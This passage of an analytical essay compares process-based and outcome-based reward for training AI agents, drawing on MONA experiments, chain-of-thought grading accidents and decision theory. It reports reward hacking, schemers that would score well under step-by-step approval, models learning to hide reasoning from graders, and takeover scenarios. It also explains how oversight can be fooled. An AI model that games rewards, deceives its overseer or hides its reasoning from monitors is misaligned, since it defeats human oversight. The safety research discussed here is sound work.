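MONA stops working if the approval is based on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent still optimised a single step, but the cheating returned because it quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to decide by nationality.

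Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the next, overseers estimate how useful the step would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what it does. The main experiments used this method, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer could also ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders who spotted a cheat in the agent's plan might bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still. In the least safe method, the overseer plays the task out for real and passes the reward back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

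A developer that trains agents on millions of steps will probably use a model as the overseer, and that model needs training data. Records of which steps led to passing tests are plentiful and easy to collect. An overseer trained on them may pass information about outcomes back to the agent, even though nobody looks at the result of any particular step.

The rule leaves some room for the overseer to see results. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer. One reply recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that a click opens. That would prevent many silly mistakes, and it seems safe because the agent still gains nothing from what happens later.

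*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. Heath, an independent researcher, first checked the original result against Google DeepMind's released data. In the version with a neural-network agent, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval produced no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. This confirms the published figures but is not a replication, since Heath did not repeat those training runs in full.

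Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one estimating how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a capable agent or bring the cheating back. The classifiers had also learned from examples of the cheat, and a developer would not have examples of cheats they can't recognise. Heath's pilot shows that good approval is hard to build, but it provides little evidence on whether MONA stays safe when approval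 is imperfect.

### Would a schemer survive process reward?

None of these experiments measures scheming. The cheating agents collected reward in ways the designers didn't want, and no one tested whether they had goals extending beyond the episode. A developer has to consider reward-seekers and schemers separately to estimate p from these results.

The case for MONA is strongest for a reward-seeking model. A takeover like Alex's in Cotra's story needs many steps, most of which earn nothing until the end. MONA never reinforces an early step for its later results, and an overseer who understands the step will give it a low score. The same reasoning applies to agents like those in the Hugging Face incident. If an overseer had judged every command in their earlier training, a command aimed at someone else's systems would probably have scored badly the first time.

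Even so, MONA doesn't prevent cheats that fit into a single step. In the coding task, the agent can write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen, although a penalty on long programs meant the agent gained nothing by it. They argue that single-step cheats are easier to catch and usually less harmful, because a developer can choose steps too small to do much damage. This seems right for an agent that edits files one at a time, but less so for one that sends a long email or installs a large program in one go. A model good enough to deceive its overseer in a single message could do a lot of damage even in a small step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the need for short steps may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman models, though they don't know how severe.

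The schemer that repaired the invoice program, however, would get full marks from an overseer at every step, so process reward cannot directly remove a schemer that already exists. It can help only by making schemers less likely to develop.

There is a reason to think process reward would lower the risk. Carlsmith argues that training weakens a long-term goal if pursuing it reduces reward within the episode, and MONA in effect shortens the episode to a single step. A model that gave up any approval now for something it wanted three steps later would get less reward, and training would discourage the habit. Under outcome reward, pursuing a goal a hundred steps ahead can help the agent earn its reward, so the goal could become established.

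But an agent is useful because it does things now that help later, and the approval term is meant to teach this. Carlsmith expects that using short episodes to train a model to optimise for the long term makes it more likely to develop goals that outlast the episode, as long episodes also do. MONA with good approval fits that description. It may teach the model to care about how the project turns out, because that is the simplest way to predict which steps an overseer with foresight will like.

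Byrnes's objection, that a model may acquire preferences about the future by forecasting approval, supports the same conclusion. Training strengthens those preferences as long as they lead to steps that score well. They conflict with approval only in unfamiliar situations, where a capable model's first bad step could be irreversible. The objection is plausible, and none of the MONA experiments tests it. Agents unlearned the camera cheat because they kept performing it during training and received less approval for it. Training would not correct a goal that never reduced approval during training.

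Farquhar and colleagues take this kind of objection seriously, and credit much of their concern to a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. Ngo mainly argues that training a model on one step at a time doesn't make it think one step at a time. A language model learns to predict one word at a time and still produces coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an agent could reason about its situation and choose a step that looks ordinary but commits its later self to a plan. Farquhar and colleagues reply that training gives the agent no incentive to do this. They don't expect it to happen by default, but they don't guarantee that it won't. An agent that is good in other ways may also think such a plan is a good idea, and its goals needn't match its reward.

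Ngo also doubts that approval gives better incentives than reward. To approve the right steps in a difficult project, an overseer has to predict where they lead and how good the result would be. The overseer is in effect working out an outcome reward mentally, so mistakes about what is good will carry over into the approval. Defenders of approval reply that small mistakes do less damage under approval than under outcome reward. In the boat race, for instance, a person judging each move would be unlikely to have approved of going round in circles. Ngo answers that the same attentive person could have noticed the circling under outcome reward and changed the score.

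Whether Ngo is right depends largely on whether the overseer or the agent understands the work better. If the overseer does, perhaps with the help of other models, it can see where dangerous steps lead and reject them. Approval then has an advantage over correcting the score afterwards, because it doesn't need the harm to happen first. If the agent understands the work better, the overseer will approve whatever the agent explains most convincingly. The advantage therefore shrinks as models become more capable, which is also when p rises.

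Farquhar and colleagues recommended closer monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of early 2025, reasoning that developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They thought MONA might become necessary, though not sufficient, once models looked capable of copying themselves or resisting a fix.

Researchers could test the scheming question directly by taking the Kimi K2.6 model with the implanted long-term goal, training one copy on outcomes and another on single-step approval, and comparing how each behaves when unwatched. They could also leave out the implanted goal and train for much longer on realistic work to see whether either method produces a long-term goal, but that would cost far more and might be inconclusive.

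### Grading the chain of thought can make things worse

Some developers may reward tidy reasoning as well as good actions, deliberately or by accident. Pressure on visible reasoning can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

OpenAI found in 2026 that it had applied such pressure by accident. It ran a system that detects when training grades a model's reasoning over past training runs, and found that grader models could read the chain of thought in some of the runs behind recent models. OpenAI gave an early draft of its report to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of the reinforcement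 learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded from three kinds of evidence that the accident probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the measure unaffected. When OpenAI trained models under deliberate pressure on their reasoning, various amounts of training did not change the properties it examined. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than any released model.

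Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. Its remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model admits to power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only in those. That is about 15 in every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop making these admissions without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the overall measure wouldn't move. Comparing graders might not reveal the change either. Graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree with each other around 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, which would mask an effect of 1%.

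Redwood Research put the probability that something like this happened at about 3%. If it did happen, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The more serious problem is that developers would lose evidence about the model's goals, which they would want before building the next one. Later models can also inherit the habit, because OpenAI sometimes trains them on the outputs of earlier ones.

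The assessment depends partly on how far one trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research found OpenAI's case reasonable if one assumes that the missing details support it, and "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade. The scale of the training matters a great deal because a tiny effect on the reward could add up over a very long run, but OpenAI keeps the scale secret. Outsiders have already misjudged OpenAI once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* wrongly praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, while criticising Anthropic.

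A chain of thought may become misleading even if developers don't train on it directly. Golechha, Black and Bloom, working with the UK AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway during reinforcement learning. The written reasoning matched the model's behavior in a run without a KL penalty, but not in a run with one. This penalty is commonly used to discourage training from moving a model far from its starting point. A comparison of two runs is only weak evidence. Redwood Research also notes that rewarding a model's outputs can change its reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning, and suspects that this may matter more than the small accidents.

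The loan task is poor evidence on this question. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, rewarding mentions of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent still relied on nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention it even before training. The outcome reward taught the agent to use nationality, but the monitor's penalty may have done little to stop the agent from mentioning it.

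### What r could be for each practice

**Marking reasoning steps as right or wrong** probably leaves r close to 1, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 1.1, because the ordinary agents in the MONA experiments received a score for each step and still learned to cheat. More legible reasoning might help a monitor a little, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for both a good-looking process and a good outcome can learn bad strategies that are harder to detect.

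Approving actions without seeing their results should reduce the risk, but by how much depends on which kind of dangerous model is more common. The table splits p into harm from models that want reward and harm from schemers, and gives a guess for how much of each would remain. In the middle row, half of the risk comes from reward-seekers and half from schemers. If 30% of the first half and 80% of the second remain, r = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

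| View of action approval | Share of p from models that want reward | How much of that remains | How much of the scheming risk remains | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Doubtful | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

These numbers are judgements. The experiments support the third column, but only in small models and on two-step tasks or a toy grid. The fourth column has only arguments to support it. All three rows assume that the overseer keeps information about outcomes out of the approval. If that information leaks in, r moves back towards 1, and the developer may not notice. With the middle values, action approval would reduce a p of 6% to about 3.3%.

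**Grading the chain of thought** most likely gives an r of 1 or more, because it mainly weakens the developer's defences. In the middle estimate of p, the defences fail half the time. If they fail 60% of the time once the reasoning becomes unreliable, r is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Defences can fail at most 100% of the time, so this effect can't raise r above 2. The effect is smaller for a developer that doesn't rely on reading its models' reasoning. Redwood Research says Anthropic's risk report largely didn't rely on it. For an accident on the scale of OpenAI's, a 3% chance of the worst case adds at most 0.03 to r for that model. That limit wouldn't apply to a developer that deliberately graded the reasoning in every episode.

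## How much capability does process reward cost?

On the middle estimates so far, action approval would cut the probability of the large harm from 6% to about 3.3%. But a developer may lose capability by no longer training on results. For now, this loss, c, is easiest to express as a share of the value that agents trained on outcomes would have produced. A negative c means the agents get better. Published measurements range from negative, on maths problems, to an almost total loss, in a toy world. Hardly any come from the long tasks that developers now train agents to do.

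### The early experiments on maths

The best-known comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, when language models still struggled with school maths. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested it on 1,319 others. The most outcome-based version started from five worked examples, then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The most process-based version learned to imitate full solutions written by people. When the final answer was the most common one from 96 attempts, the outcome version got 23.5% of problems wrong and the process version 22.3%. When a scoring model helped choose the answer, the error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%. The process version did slightly better both times, but it needed hundreds of tokens of human-written text per question, while the outcome version needed one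 to four.

The paper also tests something close to action approval. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next line of a solution, a scorer trained on step marks picked the best, and the process repeated until the model gave an answer. The model then trained on the picked lines. With 96 attempts per problem, its final-answer error rate was 12.9%, compared with 12.7% after training on whole solutions picked by a scorer trained on final answers, and 14.2% after training on any solution with the right answer. With a single attempt, the rates were 34.4%, 31.2% and 35.0% respectively, so approving single steps did about three points worse than scoring whole solutions. However, the step scorer had far less training data, because people had marked only 1,560 solutions.

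For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected much more marking, paying people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset. They trained one scorer on these labels and another on final answers, and had each pick the best of many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The step-trained scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. Its lead over the outcome-trained scorer was widest in calculus (86.7% to 68.9%, on only 45 questions) and narrowest in competition maths (53.2% to 49.1%).

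Those two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models. They used the large step scorer in place of human markers so that they could keep the solutions the same and change only the labels. Step labels produced better scorers at every amount of data. They attribute this to easier credit assignment, since most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere and a label saying only that the attempt failed gives the scorer little information. They think the earlier near-tie at DeepMind is consistent with this, because a little step labelling works about as well as a lot of outcome labelling and does better only when there is more of it.

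Researchers call performance lost for the sake of safety an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) put the gain at about 8% and estimated that achieving it otherwise would take roughly eight times the training compute. If the tax were also negative for agents, c would be negative and there would be no dilemma.

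### Why maths doesn't settle the matter

Uesato and colleagues gave the people marking maths solutions a reference solution to check against, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer. An overseer has no correct answer to check against when judging whether an agent should restructure a database before fixing a bug. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the same contrast, noting that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and that researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Action approval forbids estimating it that way. Step scorers may not generalise far even within maths. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing ones typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

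The maths experiments also used results in training. Uesato and colleagues had so few step marks that they built their step scorer on top of the one trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues used final answers to choose which solutions to send for marking, favouring convincing ones that were wrong. They did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their scorers only ranked its work. Both teams added step marks as an extra signal to improve accuracy, whereas a developer that adopts action approval removes a signal, and c is the capability lost as a result.

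### Are outcomes harder to learn from?

If credit assignment explains the maths results, outcome reward should fall further behind as tasks get longer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, ICML 2025) proves that this disadvantage is much smaller than people had assumed.

In their set-up an episode has H steps, and each step earns a true reward. Under process supervision the learner sees every step's reward. Under outcome supervision it sees only the total. Jia and colleagues take a list of K candidate reward functions and choose the one whose step scores add up most nearly to the totals observed. They then use it to fill in the missing step scores and train as though these had been there all along. For a dataset of n episodes, the error in estimating how well any given agent would do is at most proportional to

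H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and C measures how well the data cover what the agent does. With enough episodes the error shrinks to nothing.

A reward function that fits the total reward of every episode can't be far wrong about individual steps. In a single episode, it could overrate one step, underrate the next, and still get the total right. But many episodes pass through the same state with different beginnings and endings, and errors that cancel in one combination won't cancel in the others.

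The proof needs several things to be true:

- The data must include whatever the trained agent will do. C is the largest ratio between how often the agent takes an action in some state and how often the data show it. If the agent runs a command in 10% of episodes and the data contain it in 1%, the ratio is 10. If the data never contain it, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.
- The true reward function must be on the list of candidates.
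- The total must equal the sum of the true step rewards. A test suite that the agent can fool breaks this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover reward hacking.
- The reader must be willing to ignore polynomial factors in H. For a fixed error, the number of episodes that the bound requires grows with the cube of H, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by a thousand. This is an upper limit, and the real penalty may be much smaller.

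The coverage condition is very hard for language-model agents to meet. Jia and colleagues note that when the state is all the text so far, covering single steps becomes essentially the same as covering whole episodes. If a trained agent is twice as likely as the agent that collected the data to make each of its 20 choices, C could be as low as 2 when episodes keep returning to common states, but it is 2²⁰, or about a million, when every transcript is unique. Process supervision needs coverage too, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but neither has a useful guarantee when C is that large.

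The theorem weakens one reason for expecting process reward to produce more capable agents. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms, in which case better algorithms could close it. The theorem also gives no reason to expect process reward to produce less capable agents, because both kinds of supervision convey the same true reward in its set-up. In reality, the overseer's scores differ from the true reward, and that difference produces c.

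Jia and colleagues also prove that scoring steps by their advantage leads to the same best behaviour as the original reward. An action's advantage is how much better it does than a given agent would do on average in the same situation. The usual way to estimate it is to play out the rest of the task and see what happens, but a developer following MONA can't do this, because that would put outcomes back into the approval.

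### Moves that an overseer can't approve

In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players thought was a blunder until they understood after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce such a move with MONA. An overseer rating the move in advance would have given it a low score, so training would have discouraged it. Outcome reward doesn't require anyone to understand the move, since it reinforces whatever wins. Uesato and colleagues give a more commercial example. A developer can train a model to lay out computer chips by measuring each layout's power consumption and area, but approving each placement would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

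It is much less clear how much capability is lost by missing such moves. The overseer only has to recognise a good step, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that judging a plan is usually easier than making one. They expect that MONA agents could still be strongly superhuman. Go is also an unusually favourable case for outcome reward, because winning is perfectly defined. Where the score is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or a mistake that the score doesn't penalise, and an agent trained with process reward learns neither.

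Small disagreements between agent and overseer can add up over a long task. Suppose the overseer wrongly rejects a necessary step 1% of the time, and the agent cannot finish the task without that step. The agent then completes 90% of ten-step tasks (0.99¹⁰), 61% of fifty-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. Real agents can usually find another way to finish, so these figures overstate the loss, but c probably does grow with the length of the task.

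Better oversight would reduce the capability lost to process reward. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using AI to help people judge AI. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but a second model can point to a flaw in a few lines, and the lawyer only has to judge those. The evidence the paper reviews is mixed. Raters caught more bugs in code with help from critique models. But in two studies, debates between people did not significantly improve a judge's accuracy, and a later study found that debate helped when strong human debaters took part but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

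A developer could also let the agent argue for a step that looks odd. That might have won approval for move 37, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent benefits from any persuasive explanation. Lowering c this way may therefore raise r.

### Where results are slow or misleading

Process reward may produce the more capable agent when a developer can't get good results to train on. A coding agent whose tests take ten minutes can produce 144 results a day on one machine. If an agent forecasts a vaccine's effects over twenty years, the developer has to wait twenty years for the first result. Ought argues that people already handle such cases by checking the reasoning. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment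 plan.

Ought proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system would search for studies, then check whether each one's participants resembled that person, whether it was a randomised trial and how likely it was to be biased. People can give feedback on each answer without waiting to see how the person's health turns out.

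Ought also gives the best argument against relying on this. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems of this kind, and systems trained end to end outperformed them by a wide margin and replaced them. But both fields had plenty of quick, fairly reliable scores, which policy advice lacks.

Misleading results can have the same effect as missing ones, as happened with the gamed tests in MONA's coding task. These findings fit Uesato and colleagues' suggestion to use outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process feedback for the rest.

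### Step scores in long coding tasks

Researchers have worked harder on rewards for long tasks in software engineering than in any other field. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents with a second model that scores intermediate steps against a rubric, a written list of criteria. It reports that this method substantially improves models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real coding problems. The method also includes 60,000 new training problems and a way of discarding weak actions while the agent works, so the improvement can't be attributed to the step scores.

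These step scores also depend partly on outcomes. To prepare training data, Han and colleagues run each candidate action in a sandbox and reward it for improving the test results and for moving towards a hidden correct repair. The rejected actions later help train the step scorer. Han and colleagues also keep the pass-or-fail reward.

Four other methods also use either the result or the correct answer. According to the survey in *SWE-MILE* (2026), VeRPO turns the results of individual tests into a denser reward, and P2T works backwards from a known correct patch. SWE-Shepherd trains its step scorer partly on test feedback. G-RA rewards well-formed tool calls only once the final reward passes a threshold. All four may well make agents more capable, but that would show that agents benefit from more detailed feedback about outcomes, which if anything suggests that removing this feedback would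 make them less capable.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* offers a partial alternative, which is to score steps with automatic checks based on each operation's declared inputs and outputs. These checks don't depend on the final result, and an agent can't pass them by being persuasive. But checking that a function returned a valid date doesn't establish that it is the right date for the invoice.

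None of these studies measures c for agents. To do that, researchers would need to train the same agent twice on long tasks with the same compute, once on test results and once on approval that doesn't depend on those results, and compare the two on tests neither could have gamed. They would also have to count the extra oversight, since a fifty-step episode needs fifty judgements instead of one run of the tests.

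### What developers' choices reveal

Frontier developers' public statements about their rewards omit most of the details. The reports of accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic show that both companies use models as graders in reinforcement learning, but not how much of the reward depends on results.

The industry's choice of outcome reward is only weak evidence that c is positive, and little evidence of its size. Developers might not have switched to process reward because c is large. Farquhar and colleagues' advice against using MONA yet fits that explanation, since it partly reflects a possible loss of performance. But habit could also explain part of the pattern. Ought wrote in 2022 that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting process feedback, and a research taste that favoured outcomes even where they worked worse.

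### Rough values for c

The table gives c as a share of the value that agents would produce under outcome reward. For maths, c is the share of correct answers lost or gained.

| Type of task | Likely c | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with checkable steps | −14% to +5% | Measured for step marking: the gain from Lightman and colleagues' exam questions, the loss from Uesato and colleagues' single attempts |
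| Coding where the agent can weaken its own tests | Below zero | Measured in one two-step task by Farquhar and colleagues |
| Toy grid with weak learned approval | About 88% | Measured by Heath in one short run, compared with perfect approval |
| Coding with thorough hidden tests | 5% to 30%, perhaps 15% | Conjecture |
| Problems with an exact score, such as Go or chip layout | 30% or more | Conjecture, supported by move 37 |
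| Forecasting, policy and open-ended research | −20% to +10% | Conjecture |

The toy-grid figure is more a warning about bad approval than a forecast. Heath concludes that the remaining engineering problem is to build approval models with enough foresight to keep the agent useful. The 15% figure for well-tested coding is based on the assumption that developers largely solve this problem. The overseer would then recognise most sensible steps, and the loss would come from unusual solutions and long chains of approvals.

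A developer's overall c depends on what its agents do. Suppose 60% of their value comes from well-tested coding with a c of 15%, 30% from slow or vaguely measured work at −5%, and 10% from exact-score problems at 40%. The overall c is then 9 − 1.5 + 4, or 11.5%. If c for coding were 5% instead, the overall figure would be 5.5%, and if it were 30%, the overall figure would be 20.5%. About 10% seems a reasonable middle value, with anything from zero to 30% defensible. The figure would probably rise as agents outgrow their overseers, because overseers would mistake more of the agents' best ideas for errors.

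## How should the two possible mistakes be weighed?

To compare a 10% loss of capability with a small chance of permanently losing control of its agents, a developer has to measure both in the same units. The easiest unit is the capability loss itself, so let c = 1 and let D be how many times worse losing control would be. As an illustration, suppose D is 100 and r is 0.4. This value of r falls between the hopeful and middle guesses for action approval, and 100 is just a round number.

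### The decision table

We call the state of the world dangerous if outcome reward would lead to the large harm, and harmless otherwise. The probability of the dangerous state is p.

| | Loss in the harmless state | Loss in the dangerous state | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 | D = 100 | pD |
| Process reward | c = 1 | c + rD = 41 | c + rpD |

The loss of 41 is an average. In the dangerous state, process reward still leaves a 40% chance of the harm, and the developer loses 101 if the harm occurs and 1 if it doesn't.

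The two regimes are equally good when their expected losses match:

pD = c + rpD

p(1 − r)D = c

p* = c / ((1 − r)D)

Process reward is the better bet whenever p is above the break-even probability, p*. In the example, p* = 1/(0.6 × 100) = 1/60, or about 1.7%. At the middle estimate of p, 6%, process reward is better because it loses 3.4 on average, while outcome reward loses 6. At the sceptical estimate of 1%, outcome reward is better because it loses 1 on average, while process reward loses 1.4.

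The break-even probability rises slowly at first as r increases, then steeply. It is 2.2% at the middle guess of r = 0.55. At the doubtful guess of 0.85 it is 6.7%, just above the middle estimate of p, and at 0.9 it reaches 10%. At r = 1 or above, no probability of scheming is high enough to justify grading the chain of thought. A developer might still mark reasoning steps where that makes the model more capable, as it did in maths, because c is then negative.

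The size of D depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose it expects its agents to earn $300 billion over three years, and process reward would cost a tenth of that, $30 billion. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion and counts only its own ruin, D is 50 and p* is 3.3%. If it counts everyone's losses, at a modest $100,000 for each of eight billion people, the harm is $800 trillion, D is about 27,000 and p* is about 0.006%. Counting what users lose would also raise c, but even a tenfold increase would raise p* to only 0.06%. Two developers with the same evidence about scheming could reasonably make opposite choices just because they count different losses.

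One reason Farquhar and colleagues gave for not using MONA yet was that people were using agents in relatively low-stakes ways. This implies that D in the table was small, which becomes less true as developers give agents more access.

### Choosing without a probability

Some decision rules don't require p. The best known is minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and which the economist Charles Manski has since applied to public policy. As Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have been, given the true state of the world. A decision-maker who follows the rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

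In the harmless state, outcome reward is best, so process reward has a regret of 1. In the dangerous state, process reward is best, so outcome reward has a regret of 100 − 41 = 59. The largest regrets are therefore 59 for outcome reward and 1 for process reward, so a developer following the rule picks process reward without estimating p.

However, comparing 59 with 1 directly is equivalent to setting p to 50%, and hardly any published estimates are that high. The expected loss from outcome reward minus that from process reward is 59p − (1 − p), which is zero at p = 1/60.

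The rule does badly when p is tiny. At p = 0.1%, outcome reward loses 0.1 on average and process reward loses 1.04, about ten times as much. If p were one in a million, the developer with $30 billion at stake would give up that sum to avoid an expected loss of $1.8 million. Savage came to distrust such rules, and in the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics* he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of one school of statistics and argued that careful study leads almost inexorably to personal probabilities.

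The answer also depends on which states the developer lists. Splitting the table by what each regime would cause gives four cases:

| What would happen | Loss under outcome reward | Loss under process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither regime causes the harm | 0 | 1 |
| Only outcome reward causes it | 100 | 1 |
| Both cause it | 100 | 101 |
| Only process reward causes it | 0 | 101 |

With the first three rows, the largest regret is 99 for outcome reward and 1 for process reward. Adding the fourth raises process reward's largest regret to 101, so the rule now favours outcome reward. The fourth case could happen if, for example, training on approval made an agent so persuasive that it talked its overseer into something disastrous. This seems much less likely than the second case, but the rule gives no weight to likelihood once a case is on the list. Manski says that the list should contain only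 credible possibilities, but deciding what counts as credible is a judgement about probability. The list also cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that decision theory deals with "known unknowns".

A decision-maker can slightly lower the largest regret by splitting the population between the two options. The formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) multiplies the two regrets and divides by their sum, which here gives 59/60, or about 0.98, instead of 1. The developer would train one agent in sixty on outcomes and the rest on process. Splitting makes sense for medical treatments, where treating fewer people badly does proportionately less damage, but it makes much less sense if one dangerous agent is enough to cause the whole harm.

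Minimax regret is still useful for finding out which unknowns matter. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI laboratory that must commit to a fixed division of its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan models 13 possibilities and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability. In the ten where safety work does not also speed up capability, the chosen division comes within 0.28 points of the best one tested. Most of the regret comes from the other three. In one version of the model, learning whether safety work speeds up capability would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

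The same exercise works for reward regimes. With D = 100 and r = 0.4, learning whether p is 3% or 30% would not change the choice, but learning that r is 0.98 would.

### Precautionary rules

One precautionary rule, known as maximin, is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. In the two-state table, the worst cases are 100 for outcome reward and 41 for process reward, so the rule favours process reward. In the four-case table, they are 100 and 101, because the harm can occur under either regime and process reward adds c, so the rule favours outcome reward. The two tables describe the same situation and differ only in whether they average over the 40% chance that process reward fails. Maximin is therefore a poor guide to this decision.

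A developer could instead reject any regime whose probability of the harm exceeds a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling is 5% over three years and p is 6%, outcome reward fails and process reward passes at 2.4%, regardless of its disadvantages. If the ceiling is 2%, both fail, and the developer has to restrict its agents or stop.

The hard part is setting the number. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping each company's existential risk, with 1% a month as an example. Over three years, that cap would allow a total risk of about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶), so even the alarmed estimate of p would pass.

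To apply a ceiling, a developer also needs to know how well its safeguards work. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how a regulator could guarantee a ceiling without knowing how productive safety research is, by planning for the lowest productivity it can't rule out instead of its best estimate. A developer planning the same way would use the highest r it can't rule out. For scheming, on present evidence, that is 1, because no experiment has shown that action approval prevents any scheming. A developer this cautious about the remedy would therefore assume that process reward doesn't reduce scheming, even though caution about the harm was the reason for considering it.

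### Can a large enough D settle any argument?

The break-even probability p* shrinks towards zero as D grows. If D is a million, p* is one in 600,000, and someone who counts all future generations could make D larger still. An advocate of process reward could then win the argument just by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call following the arithmetic this far "fanaticism". *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more practical worry that a regulator might greatly overestimate how likely or how severe an AI catastrophe would be.

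This objection applies to expected value, and even more to minimax regret. If (1 − r)D is more than twice c, a developer following minimax regret in the two-state table chooses process reward however small p is. A ceiling avoids the problem because it does not depend on D, but for the same reason it treats the ruin of one company and the loss of human control over the future as equally serious.

Refusing to follow the arithmetic also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant properties. Under reckless theories, people should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better. Under timid theories, people may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under theories that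 are neither reckless nor timid, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two properties. It would be too timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because you have a lottery ticket.

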